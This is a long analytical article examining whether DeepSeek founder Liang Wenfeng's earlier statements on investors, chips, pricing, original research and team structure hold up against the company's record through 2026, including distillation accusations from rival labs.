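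Who the backers are may matter more than what they can demand. Few of the big ones are traditional venture funds. ET Net lists a carmaker's investment arm, phone makers, food delivery and travel companies, chip firms and the two telephone operators among the second-round investors, and describes the group as covering the whole chain from power generation to finished devices. According to World Journal, most industrial investors want to use the technology and collaborate, while financial investors care more about the price. Kong noticed that the valuation stayed at about 500 billion yuan even as the round doubled in size, and inferred that Liang cared more about which shareholders he had than about getting the highest price. That is plausible, though Liang may simply have kept to a price agreed in the summer.

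This kind of investor has less need to sell its shares and more need for DeepSeek's models, chips business or goodwill. Some ties already run both ways. DeepSeek's own fund bought about 175 million yuan of shares when CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, went public, according to JRJ, and CXMT was on the list of new DeepSeek shareholders in November. Such ties could pull the lab towards its partners' projects, a different danger from the one Liang described to Yu.

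The lock-up only delays the pressure Liang described, because investors who cannot sell until 2031 still care what their stakes will be worth then. Huxiu warns that investors may leave in five years, just as staff become free to cash in their options, so DeepSeek could lose capital and people together. It considers the risk greatest if research has not paid off by then.

### The planned listing

DeepSeek may not wait that long. According to Kong, it started preparing in late August to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, and planned to file its prospectus by the end of 2026. Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, became chief financial officer in September. By October the target was early 2027, Mint reported.

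Anthropic's record share sale in November has since triggered a sell-off in AI stocks, and the Financial Times reported that China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings. Shares in Z.ai had dropped more than 85% from their June peak, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). DeepSeek still hoped to list in early 2027, but it may have to wait or accept a lower price.

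A listing would give early investors the exit that Liang said they always wanted, although it isn't clear whether the five-year lock-up would survive one. It would give new shareholders little power. Even if DeepSeek sold another tenth of itself, Liang would keep about 61% of the shares, plus the partnership votes. Most public shareholders who disliked a lack of products could only sell their shares.

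That could still hurt him through his staff. Liang called the team's stability the one interest he could not give up, and he has secured it with options. Once the shares trade, employees will be able to see every day what their options are worth. If the shares fell as Z.ai's have, the researchers would have a reason to leave, and Liang would have a reason to raise the share price, which for an AI company in 2026 usually means increasing sales faster. The June terms protect him from investors who can vote, but not from pressure over the share price. DeepSeek would also have to publish its accounts regularly, and The Information reported that it made a net loss in the first seven months of 2026.

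None of this breaks a commitment, because Liang never made one about listing. But the reason he gave in 2023 for finding investors difficult applies at least as well to public shareholders as to venture capitalists, and he now plans to have many public shareholders.

### Money and chips

In the other half of his 2024 answer, Liang said that chip bans, not money, were the problem. DeepSeek has since raised 156 billion yuan, but he was describing its position in July 2024, when American restrictions meant that no sum of money could legally buy Nvidia's best chips in China. His claim was still a little too strong, because Nvidia could sell China a weaker chip, the H20, and a richer lab could have bought more of those.

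By 2026 Liang had a new chip supplier, Huawei, which had promised DeepSeek about 16,000 of its 950 chips, he told investors in May. He thought China's chip problem was now mainly production capacity. DeepSeek's whole stock of chips was then equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s, according to HK01's summary of the transcript. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, ten times the allocation Liang described in May.

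DeepSeek can now make up for the ban by spending more, as fast as Huawei can make the chips, which was not possible in 2024. Liang estimated that four Huawei 950s do the work of one Nvidia GB300. If the Inner Mongolia chips are 950s, all 160,000 would match about 40,000 GB300s, and DeepSeek must pay to buy, house and power four times as many devices. A hedge fund founder's savings would cover little of the cost at that scale.

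Liang has changed his mind about part of this. In 2024 he told Yu that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people, and that it certainly did not lack capital. In May 2026 he told investors that the only gap between China and the United States was in resources, above all computing power. He said that even the talent gap came from the lack of chips, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Yet he also said at the same meeting that money and resources were not the problem. He said shortages might delay DeepSeek by six months or a year, but it would still reach AGI if the team stayed together.

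These two statements are just about compatible, since the first is about catching up with the American labs and the second is about getting there eventually. Together with the scale of the fundraising, they suggest that by 2026 Liang minded the delay more than he had in 2024, when he was content to let DeepSeek move at its own pace.

Liang's claim about chips has held up better than his claim about money. Huawei chips already process many of DeepSeek's customers' requests, and at off-peak prices each card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. DeepSeek is also shifting more of its training to Huawei, but in October it still needed Nvidia's chips for the most complex training, the Journal reported. Liang cares most about that work, and the American ban still hinders it, as he said in 2024.

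## Prices that neither subsidise nor overcharge

Yu began the 2024 interview with the price war that V2 had started, and Liang said DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and set a price. "Our principle is that we don't subsidize nor make exorbitant profits", he said in ChinaTalk's translation. He added that V2's price was slightly above cost, and that AI should be affordable to everyone.

The principle applies to every price DeepSeek sets, but Liang's remark about a small margin was only about V2's price in the summer of 2024. In the Chinese text from Waves, he says that "this price" (这个价格) includes "a little profit" (稍微有点利润). A larger margin on a later model would contradict him only if it was exorbitant (暴利), and he never gave a figure for what counts as exorbitant.

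Nobody outside the company could check his statement at the time. Yu's introduction describes DeepSeek as profitable, unlike the big companies that were paying subsidies, but she gives no costs. DeepSeek published some costs the following year, for different models.

### One day in February 2025

DeepSeek's *Day 6* post of 1 March 2025 covers the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time. On average, V3 and R1 together used 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which gives a daily cost of 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072.

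It then calculated how much it would have earned from the day's tokens at R1's prices. Input is cheaper when the system can reuse stored work from an earlier request, which developers call a cache hit.

- 342 billion cached input tokens, at $0.14 per million, come to about $48,000.
- 266 billion new input tokens, at $0.55, come to about $146,000.
- 168 billion output tokens, at $2.19, come to about $368,000.

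DeepSeek's total revenue would have been $562,027 and its profit $474,955, or 545% of cost. Most companies state profit as a share of revenue, and by that measure it is about 84.5%.

DeepSeek called this revenue theoretical and wrote that its real revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and customers paid less at night. Chen (2025) reported in *AI by night* that the night discount was up to 75% and had started two days before the measurement ended.

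At V3's prices at the time (7 cents for cached input, 27 cents for new input and $1.10 for output), the same tokens would have earned about $281,000, still more than three times the cost. R1 was built from V3 and is the same size, so a token costs about the same to produce with either model, but DeepSeek charged twice as much for R1's tokens. Even in early 2025, then, it was not simply adding a small margin to its costs.

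Baptista's Reuters report kept these caveats, but ChinaTalk's essay treats the sum as money earned. The Information's revenue figures imply that DeepSeek took in about $19,000 a day in 2025, roughly 3% of the theoretical sum.

If the day in February was typical, that would not have paid for the chips either, so DeepSeek was subsidising its chatbot users heavily in 2025. It is hard to fault Liang for this, because he was talking to Yu about API prices.

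The post also leaves out the cost of researching the models, as Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) points out. So the 545% figure measures how cheaply DeepSeek can run a model it already has, and is weak evidence of whether the company makes money.

Outsiders soon found the running costs credible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt to match them using free software on 96 rented Nvidia H100 chips. The team nearly reached DeepSeek's reported throughput and put its own cost at 20 cents per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. A real service would cost more to run, because its chips stand idle when demand is low.

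### Ten months and "six times"

In May 2026 Liang gave investors a rule for setting prices. In the transcript that Gelonghui published, he says a reasonable profit means recovering the cost of a batch of equipment in ten months (十个月收回成本). He later says this "roughly corresponds to" a sixfold profit (大概对应的是六倍的利润), without explaining how.

A five-year equipment life would explain the sixfold margin. Equipment that earns back its price in ten months earns it six times over in 60 months, but only 3.6 times over in three years. Liang mentioned both periods when he stated the rule, and he later told an investor that Nvidia cards could be depreciated over five years but Huawei's over three at most. kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* explains the margin by a life of "three-to-five" years, but only a five-year life produces a sixfold return.

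Strictly, the revenue would be six times the equipment cost, and the profit would be five times that cost, minus electricity, buildings and staff. The calculation also assumes that the chips stay busy and that prices hold for five years, which is unlikely when newer models keep replacing older ones. Liang expected the multiple to fall to four or three. He didn't say why, but DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips could lower it to 3.6.

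The match Beliūnas saw with the 545% figure is rough. In the 2025 post, revenue was 6.45 times cost, which is close to six. But DeepSeek had used a rental rate for the chips, which includes the owner's profit, and had applied R1's price to every token.

Liang told the investors that he could charge more. Demand hardly responded to price, he said, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. One investor objected in an on-screen message that recovering the cost in ten months was too profitable. Liang agreed that there was room to cut the price, but said a cut would increase use only slightly because everyone could already afford the current price.

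Liang cited affordability in 2024 as a reason to cut prices, and in 2026 as a reason not to cut them further. Both his 2024 principle and his 2026 rule imply that prices should fall when costs do, the latter because cheaper equipment pays for itself sooner. But Liang was content to stop cutting prices once customers stopped complaining.

### The price list since 2024

The table lists DeepSeek's own prices in US dollars per million tokens. The input price applies to text the system has not already stored. DeepSeek introduced separate peak rates in August 2026.

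| Model and date | Input | Output | Input at peak | Output at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, May 2024 | 0.14 (1 yuan) | – | – | – |
| R1, early 2025 | 0.55 | 2.19 | – | – |
| V4-Pro, before its discount (calculated) | 1.74 | 3.48 | – | – |
| V4-Pro, June 2026 | 0.435 | 0.87 | – | – |
| V4-Flash, June 2026 | 0.14 | 0.28 | – | – |
| V4-Pro, from 16 August 2026 | 0.66 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| V4-Flash, from 16 August 2026 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
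| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September 2026 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

DeepSeek made its 75% price cut to V4-Pro permanent in May 2026. Liang seems to have been referring to this cut when he told investors that DeepSeek had priced a model high for fear of too much demand. He said the team was unhappy, and that people cheered in the company chat when he cut the price to a quarter. Analysts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* attributed the cut to better engineering and the use of Chinese chips, but also saw a deliberate attempt to get developers to build on DeepSeek's platform.

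The permanent price lasted about three months. On 13 August DeepSeek announced new rates that took effect three days later, and V4-Pro's output price at peak times is now higher than before the discount. DeepSeek said the aim was "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). A shortage of chips is a more likely explanation than a plan to draw developers in and then make them pay, since DeepSeek charges double for only 35 of the week's 168 hours, on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, when its Chinese customers are at work.

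The usually cited price rise, 2.3 to 4.5 times, matches the change for V4-Pro's output tokens. The price of V4-Pro's cached input rose sixfold off-peak and twelvefold at peak, judging by copies of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page from before and after the change. Cached input is still very cheap, at 2 to 4 cents per million tokens, but agents use a lot of it because they reread the same files and instructions at every step.

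The August prices are hard to reconcile with the ten-month rule. Even in off-peak hours, V4-Flash's rates rose to between 1.6 and 2.5 times their previous level. If the old price recovered the equipment's cost in ten months, the new one would have done so in roughly four to six, unless chips had become much more expensive. At the 118 yuan an hour that Global Times gives for each Huawei card, a card earning around the clock would bring in about 860,000 yuan in ten months, which is almost certainly several times its price. No service keeps its cards that busy, but revenue could fall well below this figure and still exceed the card's price.

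V4.1-Flash reversed part of the rise in September. Its off-peak input price is 1 yuan per million tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). That is the same as V2's price in May 2024, though V4.1-Flash is a far better model. According to Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026), the October update did not change the rates, but DeepSeek promised shorter answers, which would use fewer tokens per task.

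American rivals charge far more. In October, a million output tokens cost $20 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 in August. V4.1-Flash cost about a twentieth as much as Opus 5 at peak times and about a fortieth off-peak. Prices per token can mislead, since one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job, but V4.1-Flash is also much cheaper per task. Global Times puts its cost per coding task at about 20 cents, far less than a tenth of the cost with comparable American models.

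### Why open weights limit the margin

Open weights limit what DeepSeek can charge, because other hosts can sell the same models. If DeepSeek charges more than the most efficient host spends to run a model, customers can switch hosts without giving anything up.

Liang made this argument to the investors himself. He said that if DeepSeek took a sixfold profit, other hosts could not make money on its models, because their costs were higher. If it took a hundredfold profit, a host with twenty times its costs could still undercut it. He concluded that open weights would not hurt revenue as long as DeepSeek showed restraint. So the pricing rule is partly a moral preference and partly a way to keep competitors out.

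By the autumn some hosts were undercutting DeepSeek. Merge, a software company that lists model prices by host, showed Luminal selling V4.1-Flash at 10% below DeepSeek's off-peak rate in September, while DeepInfra had a promotion at 42 cents per million output tokens. Particle AI matched DeepSeek's off-peak rate, and Novita AI and Telnyx charged twice that. DeepSeek doubles its price during Chinese office hours, so none of the five was more expensive at those times.

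The August rise left other hosts even more room to undercut DeepSeek on V4-Flash. Doubleword sells the July version for 9 cents per million input tokens and 18 cents for output, against DeepSeek's 22 and 66 cents off-peak. Its customers do not always save money, though, because Doubleword charges 2 cents per million for cached input and DeepSeek charged 0.7. An agent's job that used 10 million cached input tokens, 500,000 new ones and 100,000 output tokens would cost about 26 cents at Doubleword, 25 cents at DeepSeek off-peak and 49 cents at DeepSeek's peak rate.

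Prices on OpenRouter move almost daily. Its listing for the October version of V4.1-Flash fell to 10.8 cents per million output tokens in mid-November, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's off-peak rate, and was back at 60 cents by 22 November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). The tracker mistakenly attributes such changes to DeepSeek, as in *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). DeepSeek had already retired V4-Flash, so it had no price of its own to cut in December. Either other hosts must have changed their prices, or OpenRouter switched from one host's price to another's.

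Liang was therefore too confident that nobody else could sell DeepSeek's models profitably. Some of these prices may be promotions, or a way to use idle chips, and he spoke before the August rise. But the hosts are likely to get cheaper still now that they can use DeepInfer.

### Cheap, but not always available

"A little profit" no longer describes what DeepSeek charges. By 2026 Liang had replaced the phrase with "a reasonable profit", and his own pricing rule works out at about six times the cost of the equipment. This doesn't break a commitment, because he only ever applied the earlier phrase to V2. As far as anyone can tell from the published costs, he has kept his rule against subsidies on the API. Whether the profits are exorbitant depends on which costs count. They look very large compared with the cost of chips, but the company as a whole was still making a loss in the first seven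 months of 2026.

The aim of making AI affordable to everyone has lasted better. But a low price helps only if DeepSeek can serve the people it attracts, and in November it began to ration its free chatbot. Users could no longer continue conversations inactive for more than seven days, could enter only about 40,000 characters at a time, and had a daily limit. CNews links this to a surge in demand. OpenRouter counted 33.6 trillion tokens for V4.1-Flash in the week of 19 to 25 October, nine times as many as the week before, and DeepSeek's status page has recorded eight incidents since the start of October.

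DeepSeek's Android app has also begun to show users what each exchange would cost at API prices. Saying "hello" would cost 0.000528 yuan at peak times, for 60 input tokens and 51 output tokens, according to United Daily News' *一句「你好」值0.00258元 DeepSeek App可查token消耗帳單*, whose headline gives the amount in New Taiwan dollars. The app marks the exchange as free, but many people in China expect a paid plan to follow. United Daily News reported that analysts at China Galaxy Securities see the limits as a sign of a wider problem with open models, in which cloud platforms, resellers and application companies collect much of the money while the developer bears the cost of its own popularity.

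A subscription would not break any promise. Liang told Yu that AI should be affordable, but he has never said that the chatbot would stay free.

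## Original research by a self-directed team

DeepSeek can sell tokens cheaply largely because of how it designs its models. Liang told Yu in 2024 that Chinese AI lacked this kind of work. He thought the real gap between China and America was between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two that people often cited. He said that as its economy developed, China should become a contributor "instead of freeriding", in ChinaTalk's translation.

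In 2023 he had been more relaxed about imitation. He told Yu that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while also studying how it worked. He said a lab could make a copy cheaply by working from public papers or adjusting an open model, but research cost more because it took many experiments, more computing power and better people.

Liang never promised that everything DeepSeek made would be new. His 2023 plan began with copying. In 2024 he stated an ambition for China and described what DeepSeek had just done with V2. His three "bets" on the way to AGI (mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language) were the areas where the lab was putting its effort, and he added that DeepSeek remained open to other possibilities.

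Liang's comments about the team were also descriptions rather than promises. He said most of the people behind V2 were fresh graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies or people a few years out of university, and none had come back from overseas. According to him, DeepSeek had no hierarchy or separate departments, and anyone could use the training chips without asking. A company can stop working this way without breaking its word, so it matters both whether his description was accurate in 2024 and whether it still is.

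### What DeepSeek invented

V2's best-known invention, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model stores data about every earlier token, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the text each time. The cache is large because a model has dozens of layers, each with many "attention heads" that process different aspects of the text and normally store separate data. With MLA, the heads in a layer share one short summary of each token, and each head computes its own data from the summary when needed. This takes some extra calculation but produces the large saving described earlier.

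Yu also quoted a researcher who said that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention. This is an exaggeration. In 2023, Google researchers had proposed a simpler way to save memory, in which groups of heads share one set of notes, and Meta had built it into its Llama models. MLA went further. Liang said it began when a young researcher who had been summarising how attention mechanisms had evolved decided to design an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work.

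V2 cost about a seventh as much to run as Llama 3 70B and a seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Yu's introduction. MLA helped reduce the cost, as did activating only a small share of V2's parameters for each token. Moonshot later adopted MLA for Kimi K2.

DeepSeek's contribution with R1 was a training method. The lab took V3's base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and the program marked them. If 4 attempts out of 16 were right, the average score was 0.25, so each right attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then made the model more likely to write as it had in the above-average attempts. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work without being shown how to reason.

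DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that training raised the accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, from about 16% to 71% on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the lab added worked examples and more training stages. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

OpenAI had said that o1 used reinforcement learning, but it kept the method secret. DeepSeek was the first lab to publish a detailed recipe for a reasoning model that good, though not the first to build one this way. Within days the American company Hugging Face started a public project to reproduce it. By September 2026 DeepSeek described supervised training followed by reinforcement learning as the standard paradigm.

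V4.1-Flash, released that month, processes the text it reads differently from the text it writes. Reading matters most for agents, which take in long files and tool results and often write little in reply. In an ordinary model, every input token passes through all the layers, because each layer makes its notes from its own results. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but most input tokens pass through only the lower 20, and the model makes the upper 20 layers' notes for the whole text directly from the output of layer 20. Each token it writes goes through all 40 layers.

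The upper layers also need detailed information on the last 128 tokens, so the model runs those tokens through the upper half. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, an ordinary 40-layer model would take 4 million steps, each passing one token through one layer. V4.1-Flash takes about 2 million steps in the lower half and only 2,560 in the upper half. It activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, whereas V4-Flash activated 13 billion for both.

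DeepSeek says that YOCO ("you only cache once"), a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues, inspired this one. In YOCO, the upper half of the model shares a single set of notes made by the lower half. DeepSeek presents its version as more flexible because each upper layer can have its own notes. But in the model it released, only one upper layer makes notes on the whole text and the other 19 reuse them, much as in YOCO. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) calls DeepSeek's design a descendant of the YOCO family.

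According to the same paper, splitting the model in two saves no memory by itself, and the savings come from other changes. Only four of the 38 layers that search the whole text make their own notes, and the model stores these notes at about four bits per number instead of eight. The notes take up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's figure and 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 89 megabytes, compared with about 39 gigabytes in the first model.

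The result is cheap and, on some tests, performs about as well as much more expensive models. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Bai (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash sostituisce il modello di punta*, an article for an Italian technology site, that V4.1-Flash's score depends on the harness and falls to 69.8% in Claude Code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8% and Opus 5 56.3%.

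Outside researchers had started building on the design by November. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) tested a variation in which the model runs some of its layers several times, using V4.1-Flash's weights for part of the work. Rivals have had less than three months to build the split into their own models.

Liang's claim about original research is easier to check than most of his others, because DeepSeek publishes its papers and weights, and the papers credit earlier work. MLA is the clearest example of a new idea. R1 and V4.1-Flash develop ideas that others had shown to be promising, as most research does, and DeepSeek published a usable method in both cases. Liang was referring to work like this when he spoke of contributing.

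DeepSeek also acknowledges where it has not innovated. Its researchers write that V4.1-Flash's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent, "introduces no algorithmic innovation", and they attribute essentially all of that stage's gains to better data and practice tasks.

### How the three bets turned out

The bet on mathematics and code has done best. Liang said that a model could teach itself in these fields, and six months later R1 supported his claim. The lab was already working on this when he spoke, having published GRPO, the scoring method that R1 used, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. It still uses GRPO.

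The newest version of the idea goes beyond problems with a single right answer. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek trained a model to invent its own practice tasks and rewarded it for making them difficult and free of errors. One agent picks a public software project and designs a change to it, and another sets up the environment. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for mistakes and ways to cheat. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash reached a rating of 3,471 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, compared with 3,289 for V4-Flash.

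Natural language was hardly a bet, since every rival was training on text too. In 2023 Liang guessed that human thinking might be a language process, so human-like AI could emerge from language models. Progress in language models doesn't settle that conjecture, but his answer accurately described the lab's priorities, since every main DeepSeek model has been a language model.

DeepSeek was late to add multimodality to its main models. When Liang told Yu in May 2023 that vision would follow language, OpenAI had already shown GPT-4 answering questions about images. DeepSeek published separate research models, including the Janus series, which interprets and generates images, and DeepSeek-OCR, which turns text into images before a model reads it. But none of its main models could take images until the experimental version of V4-Flash in August 2026. V4.1-Flash followed a few weeks later and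 was the first main model that DeepSeek trained on images and text together from the start.

The V4.1 report shows how little DeepSeek's main research had depended on images. When the researchers began collecting them, they found that the company's web crawler strongly favoured pages made up mostly of text, and they had to rebuild its starting list. In the finished training data, text-only material outweighs mixed material seven to one. The model can read images but produces only text, and its researchers acknowledge that it trails the big closed systems overall.

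DeepSeek was slow to add vision, but Liang gave no date for it in either interview, so the company still carried out the plan. Calling multimodality a "real bet" in 2024 was generous, because it took more than two years to reach the main models and seems to have been a side project at the time.

### Training on rivals' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek of a different kind of copying called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill theirs, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

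Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to Liu's CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Liang had used almost the same word in 2024 for what he thought China should stop doing. OpenAI has explained its evidence in less detail than Anthropic has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

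Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic said these exchanges involved reasoning tasks, rewriting politically sensitive questions to get past censors, and scoring answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can replace the checking program in R1's method when a question has no single right answer. Anthropic also said it had used request metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek.

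Anthropic made a much bigger accusation on 10 September, the day V4.1-Flash came out. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered operations the company had disrupted since the previous December, attributed more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February figure, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had named DeepSeek among six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024.

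Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations to Claude without telling the customers. Some of these conversations contained working passwords for a Russian government database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. If this is right, DeepSeek's customers have a more immediate complaint than Anthropic does. The 12 million figure is also harder to interpret, because DeepSeek may not have trained on every customer request it forwarded.

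Anthropic's evidence comes from its own servers, where it can see accounts, timing and the wording of requests. According to Tom's Hardware, the traffic was heavy, repetitive and focused on a few abilities, which is consistent with collecting training data and unlike ordinary use. But some of it came through companies that resell access to American models, so tracing a request to a lab took several steps that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic is also a competitor, and it used the February accusation to argue for American export controls.

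DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote, and none of the three labs had answered Anthropic's when TechInformed reported them. Elsewhere, DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models. When the journal *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told a reviewer that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

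The V4.1 report describes the data at greater length. DeepSeek says it filtered out machine-written text that added little information, including the output of "less capable models", which leaves open whether it kept text from more capable ones. The practice tasks for agents came partly from public software projects and partly from work sessions that employees and outside partners shared. NVIDIA, which offers V4-Flash to its own customers, lists the way DeepSeek collected the training data as "undisclosed".

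Claude probably had no direct part in the end of V4.1's post-training, when DeepSeek distilled more than 40 "teacher" models into the final one. The method needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which Anthropic doesn't sell access to. The teachers came from different stages of DeepSeek's own development, according to its report. But a teacher could have learned from Claude's answers earlier, so this doesn't rule out indirect copying.

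People connected with DeepSeek therefore probably sent Claude many requests, and they plausibly used some of the answers for training. Nobody has publicly shown which DeepSeek model learned from them, or how much worse it would have been without them. The boundary is also blurry, as Fortune (2026) observed when the first accusation came out. DeepSeek's own licence lets anyone train on its models' outputs, so it would not have broken a rule it imposes on others. If it did train on Claude's answers, it would still have broken Anthropic's terms.

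In 2024 Liang contrasted DeepSeek, which studied new model structures, with Chinese companies that used Llama's structure unchanged. The accusations don't undermine this part of his claim to originality, because Claude's answers don't contain a design for MLA or for splitting a model into a reading half and a writing half.

But in the same answer Liang listed data construction among the things DeepSeek had researched extensively. He estimated that China's best labs needed twice the data and computing power of the world's leaders to get the same result because they used data less efficiently, and twice the computing power again because their model designs were weaker. DeepSeek now attributes nearly all of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to data, which is where a rival's answers would help. If the accusations are true, they count against the originality of DeepSeek's recent agents much more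 than V2's. They also weaken what Liang said about freeriding, though a lab can take from others and still contribute a good deal.

### Young, local and without managers

Other evidence mostly supports Liang's account of who built V2. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unofficial English summary of a Chinese article from March, cites an analysis of 172 researchers who worked on DeepSeek's first three generations of models. More than 70% were under 30, and more than 70% had no doctorate. Before 2025 the company almost never hired experienced people.

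The claim that the team was "all local" is harder to confirm. The Business Times of Singapore describes Zizheng Pan as one of a growing number of researchers returning to China. Pan finished a doctorate in 2023, turned down the chance to stay at Nvidia and joined DeepSeek. Liang was speaking only of the V2 team, so Pan's return contradicts him only if Pan worked on that model. V2's author list doesn't show where people studied, so checking the claim would mean looking up each person.

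Outsiders know much less about how the team works. According to LabIndex, the research side had only two levels in early 2026, Liang and everyone else, and most staff went home between six and seven. Staff didn't clock in, and there were no formal performance reviews or explicit deadlines. This account agrees with what Liang told Yu, but its sources may share his view of the company. The V4.1-Flash paper lists its authors alphabetically by first name, with Liang in the middle of the W's. That fits a flat organisation, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions.

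Liang's interviews leave more room for management than readers usually remember. In 2024 he called DeepSeek "entirely bottom-up" but added a few sentences later that it assigned resources from the top once an idea showed promise. MLA, for example, began as one person's idea, and a team was then formed to develop it. His 2023 remark about having no KPIs (numerical targets for staff) came in an answer about High-Flyer and its sales staff.

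Liang made a more limited claim to investors in May 2026. ChinaTalk's essay on the leaked transcript reports that management tries to keep assigned tasks to no more than half of employees' working time. In the other half, they can pursue whatever research interests them, as long as computing power is available. In 2024 they could use the chips "anytime without approval". The new condition suggests that employees now have to compete for chips, though it doesn't contradict the 2024 statement, since nobody can use chips that are already busy.

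Half of a researcher's time is still an unusual amount of freedom. But Liang reported this goal to people he wanted money from, and outsiders cannot check it. At the same meeting, as mentioned earlier, he said that about half the company was labelling data. Both statements can be true if labelling was assigned work that took up only part of each person's week. Otherwise, many people at DeepSeek had much less freedom that spring than the rule suggests.

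### Growth and experienced engineers

A team without managers is easier to run when it is small. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* reports that DeepSeek's core team had about 150 people in early 2025, and that the whole company had more than 300 by the time V4 came out in April 2026. In June the company said it wanted to at least double every department.

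The author list of the V4.1 report suggests that DeepSeek grew quickly. It names about 465 people in research and engineering and roughly 125 more in business and compliance. The list probably includes interns and people who helped only briefly, but it is a better guide to the company's size than the press's figure of about 300, which dated from the spring. When Liang said "we don't have hierarchies," the company was perhaps a quarter of this size.

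DeepSeek is also hiring different people, beyond the product staff it sought for its coding agent. In September it advertised about 150 posts, all for engineers with two to ten years of experience and none in research. Cui Tianyi, who leads the Harness team, explained that computing becomes far more complex at a large scale. V4.1's training supports his point, since it needed millions of isolated test environments running at once.

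In 2023, Liang said that High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people. He also told Yu that looking for ready-made experience was right for short-term goals, but that ability, creativity and love of the work mattered more in the long run. By that standard, DeepSeek's hiring in September suggests that it had taken on many short-term goals. It was running a paid service that customers relied on, and an outage would cost it money. Liang's description of a team of mostly recent graduates no longer covers the whole company, although it may still fit the researchers.

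### Who left

LabIndex names four important people who left DeepSeek between early 2025 and early 2026. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent. Guo Daya, a core author of R1, and Wei Haoran, the lead author of DeepSeek-OCR, left around the start of 2026. Ruan Chong, who had worked on Janus and had been with Liang since the High-Flyer years, left in early 2025 and later joined a self-driving company. Wei and Ruan had specialised in images, the slowest of the three bets, but neither is known to have left for that reason.

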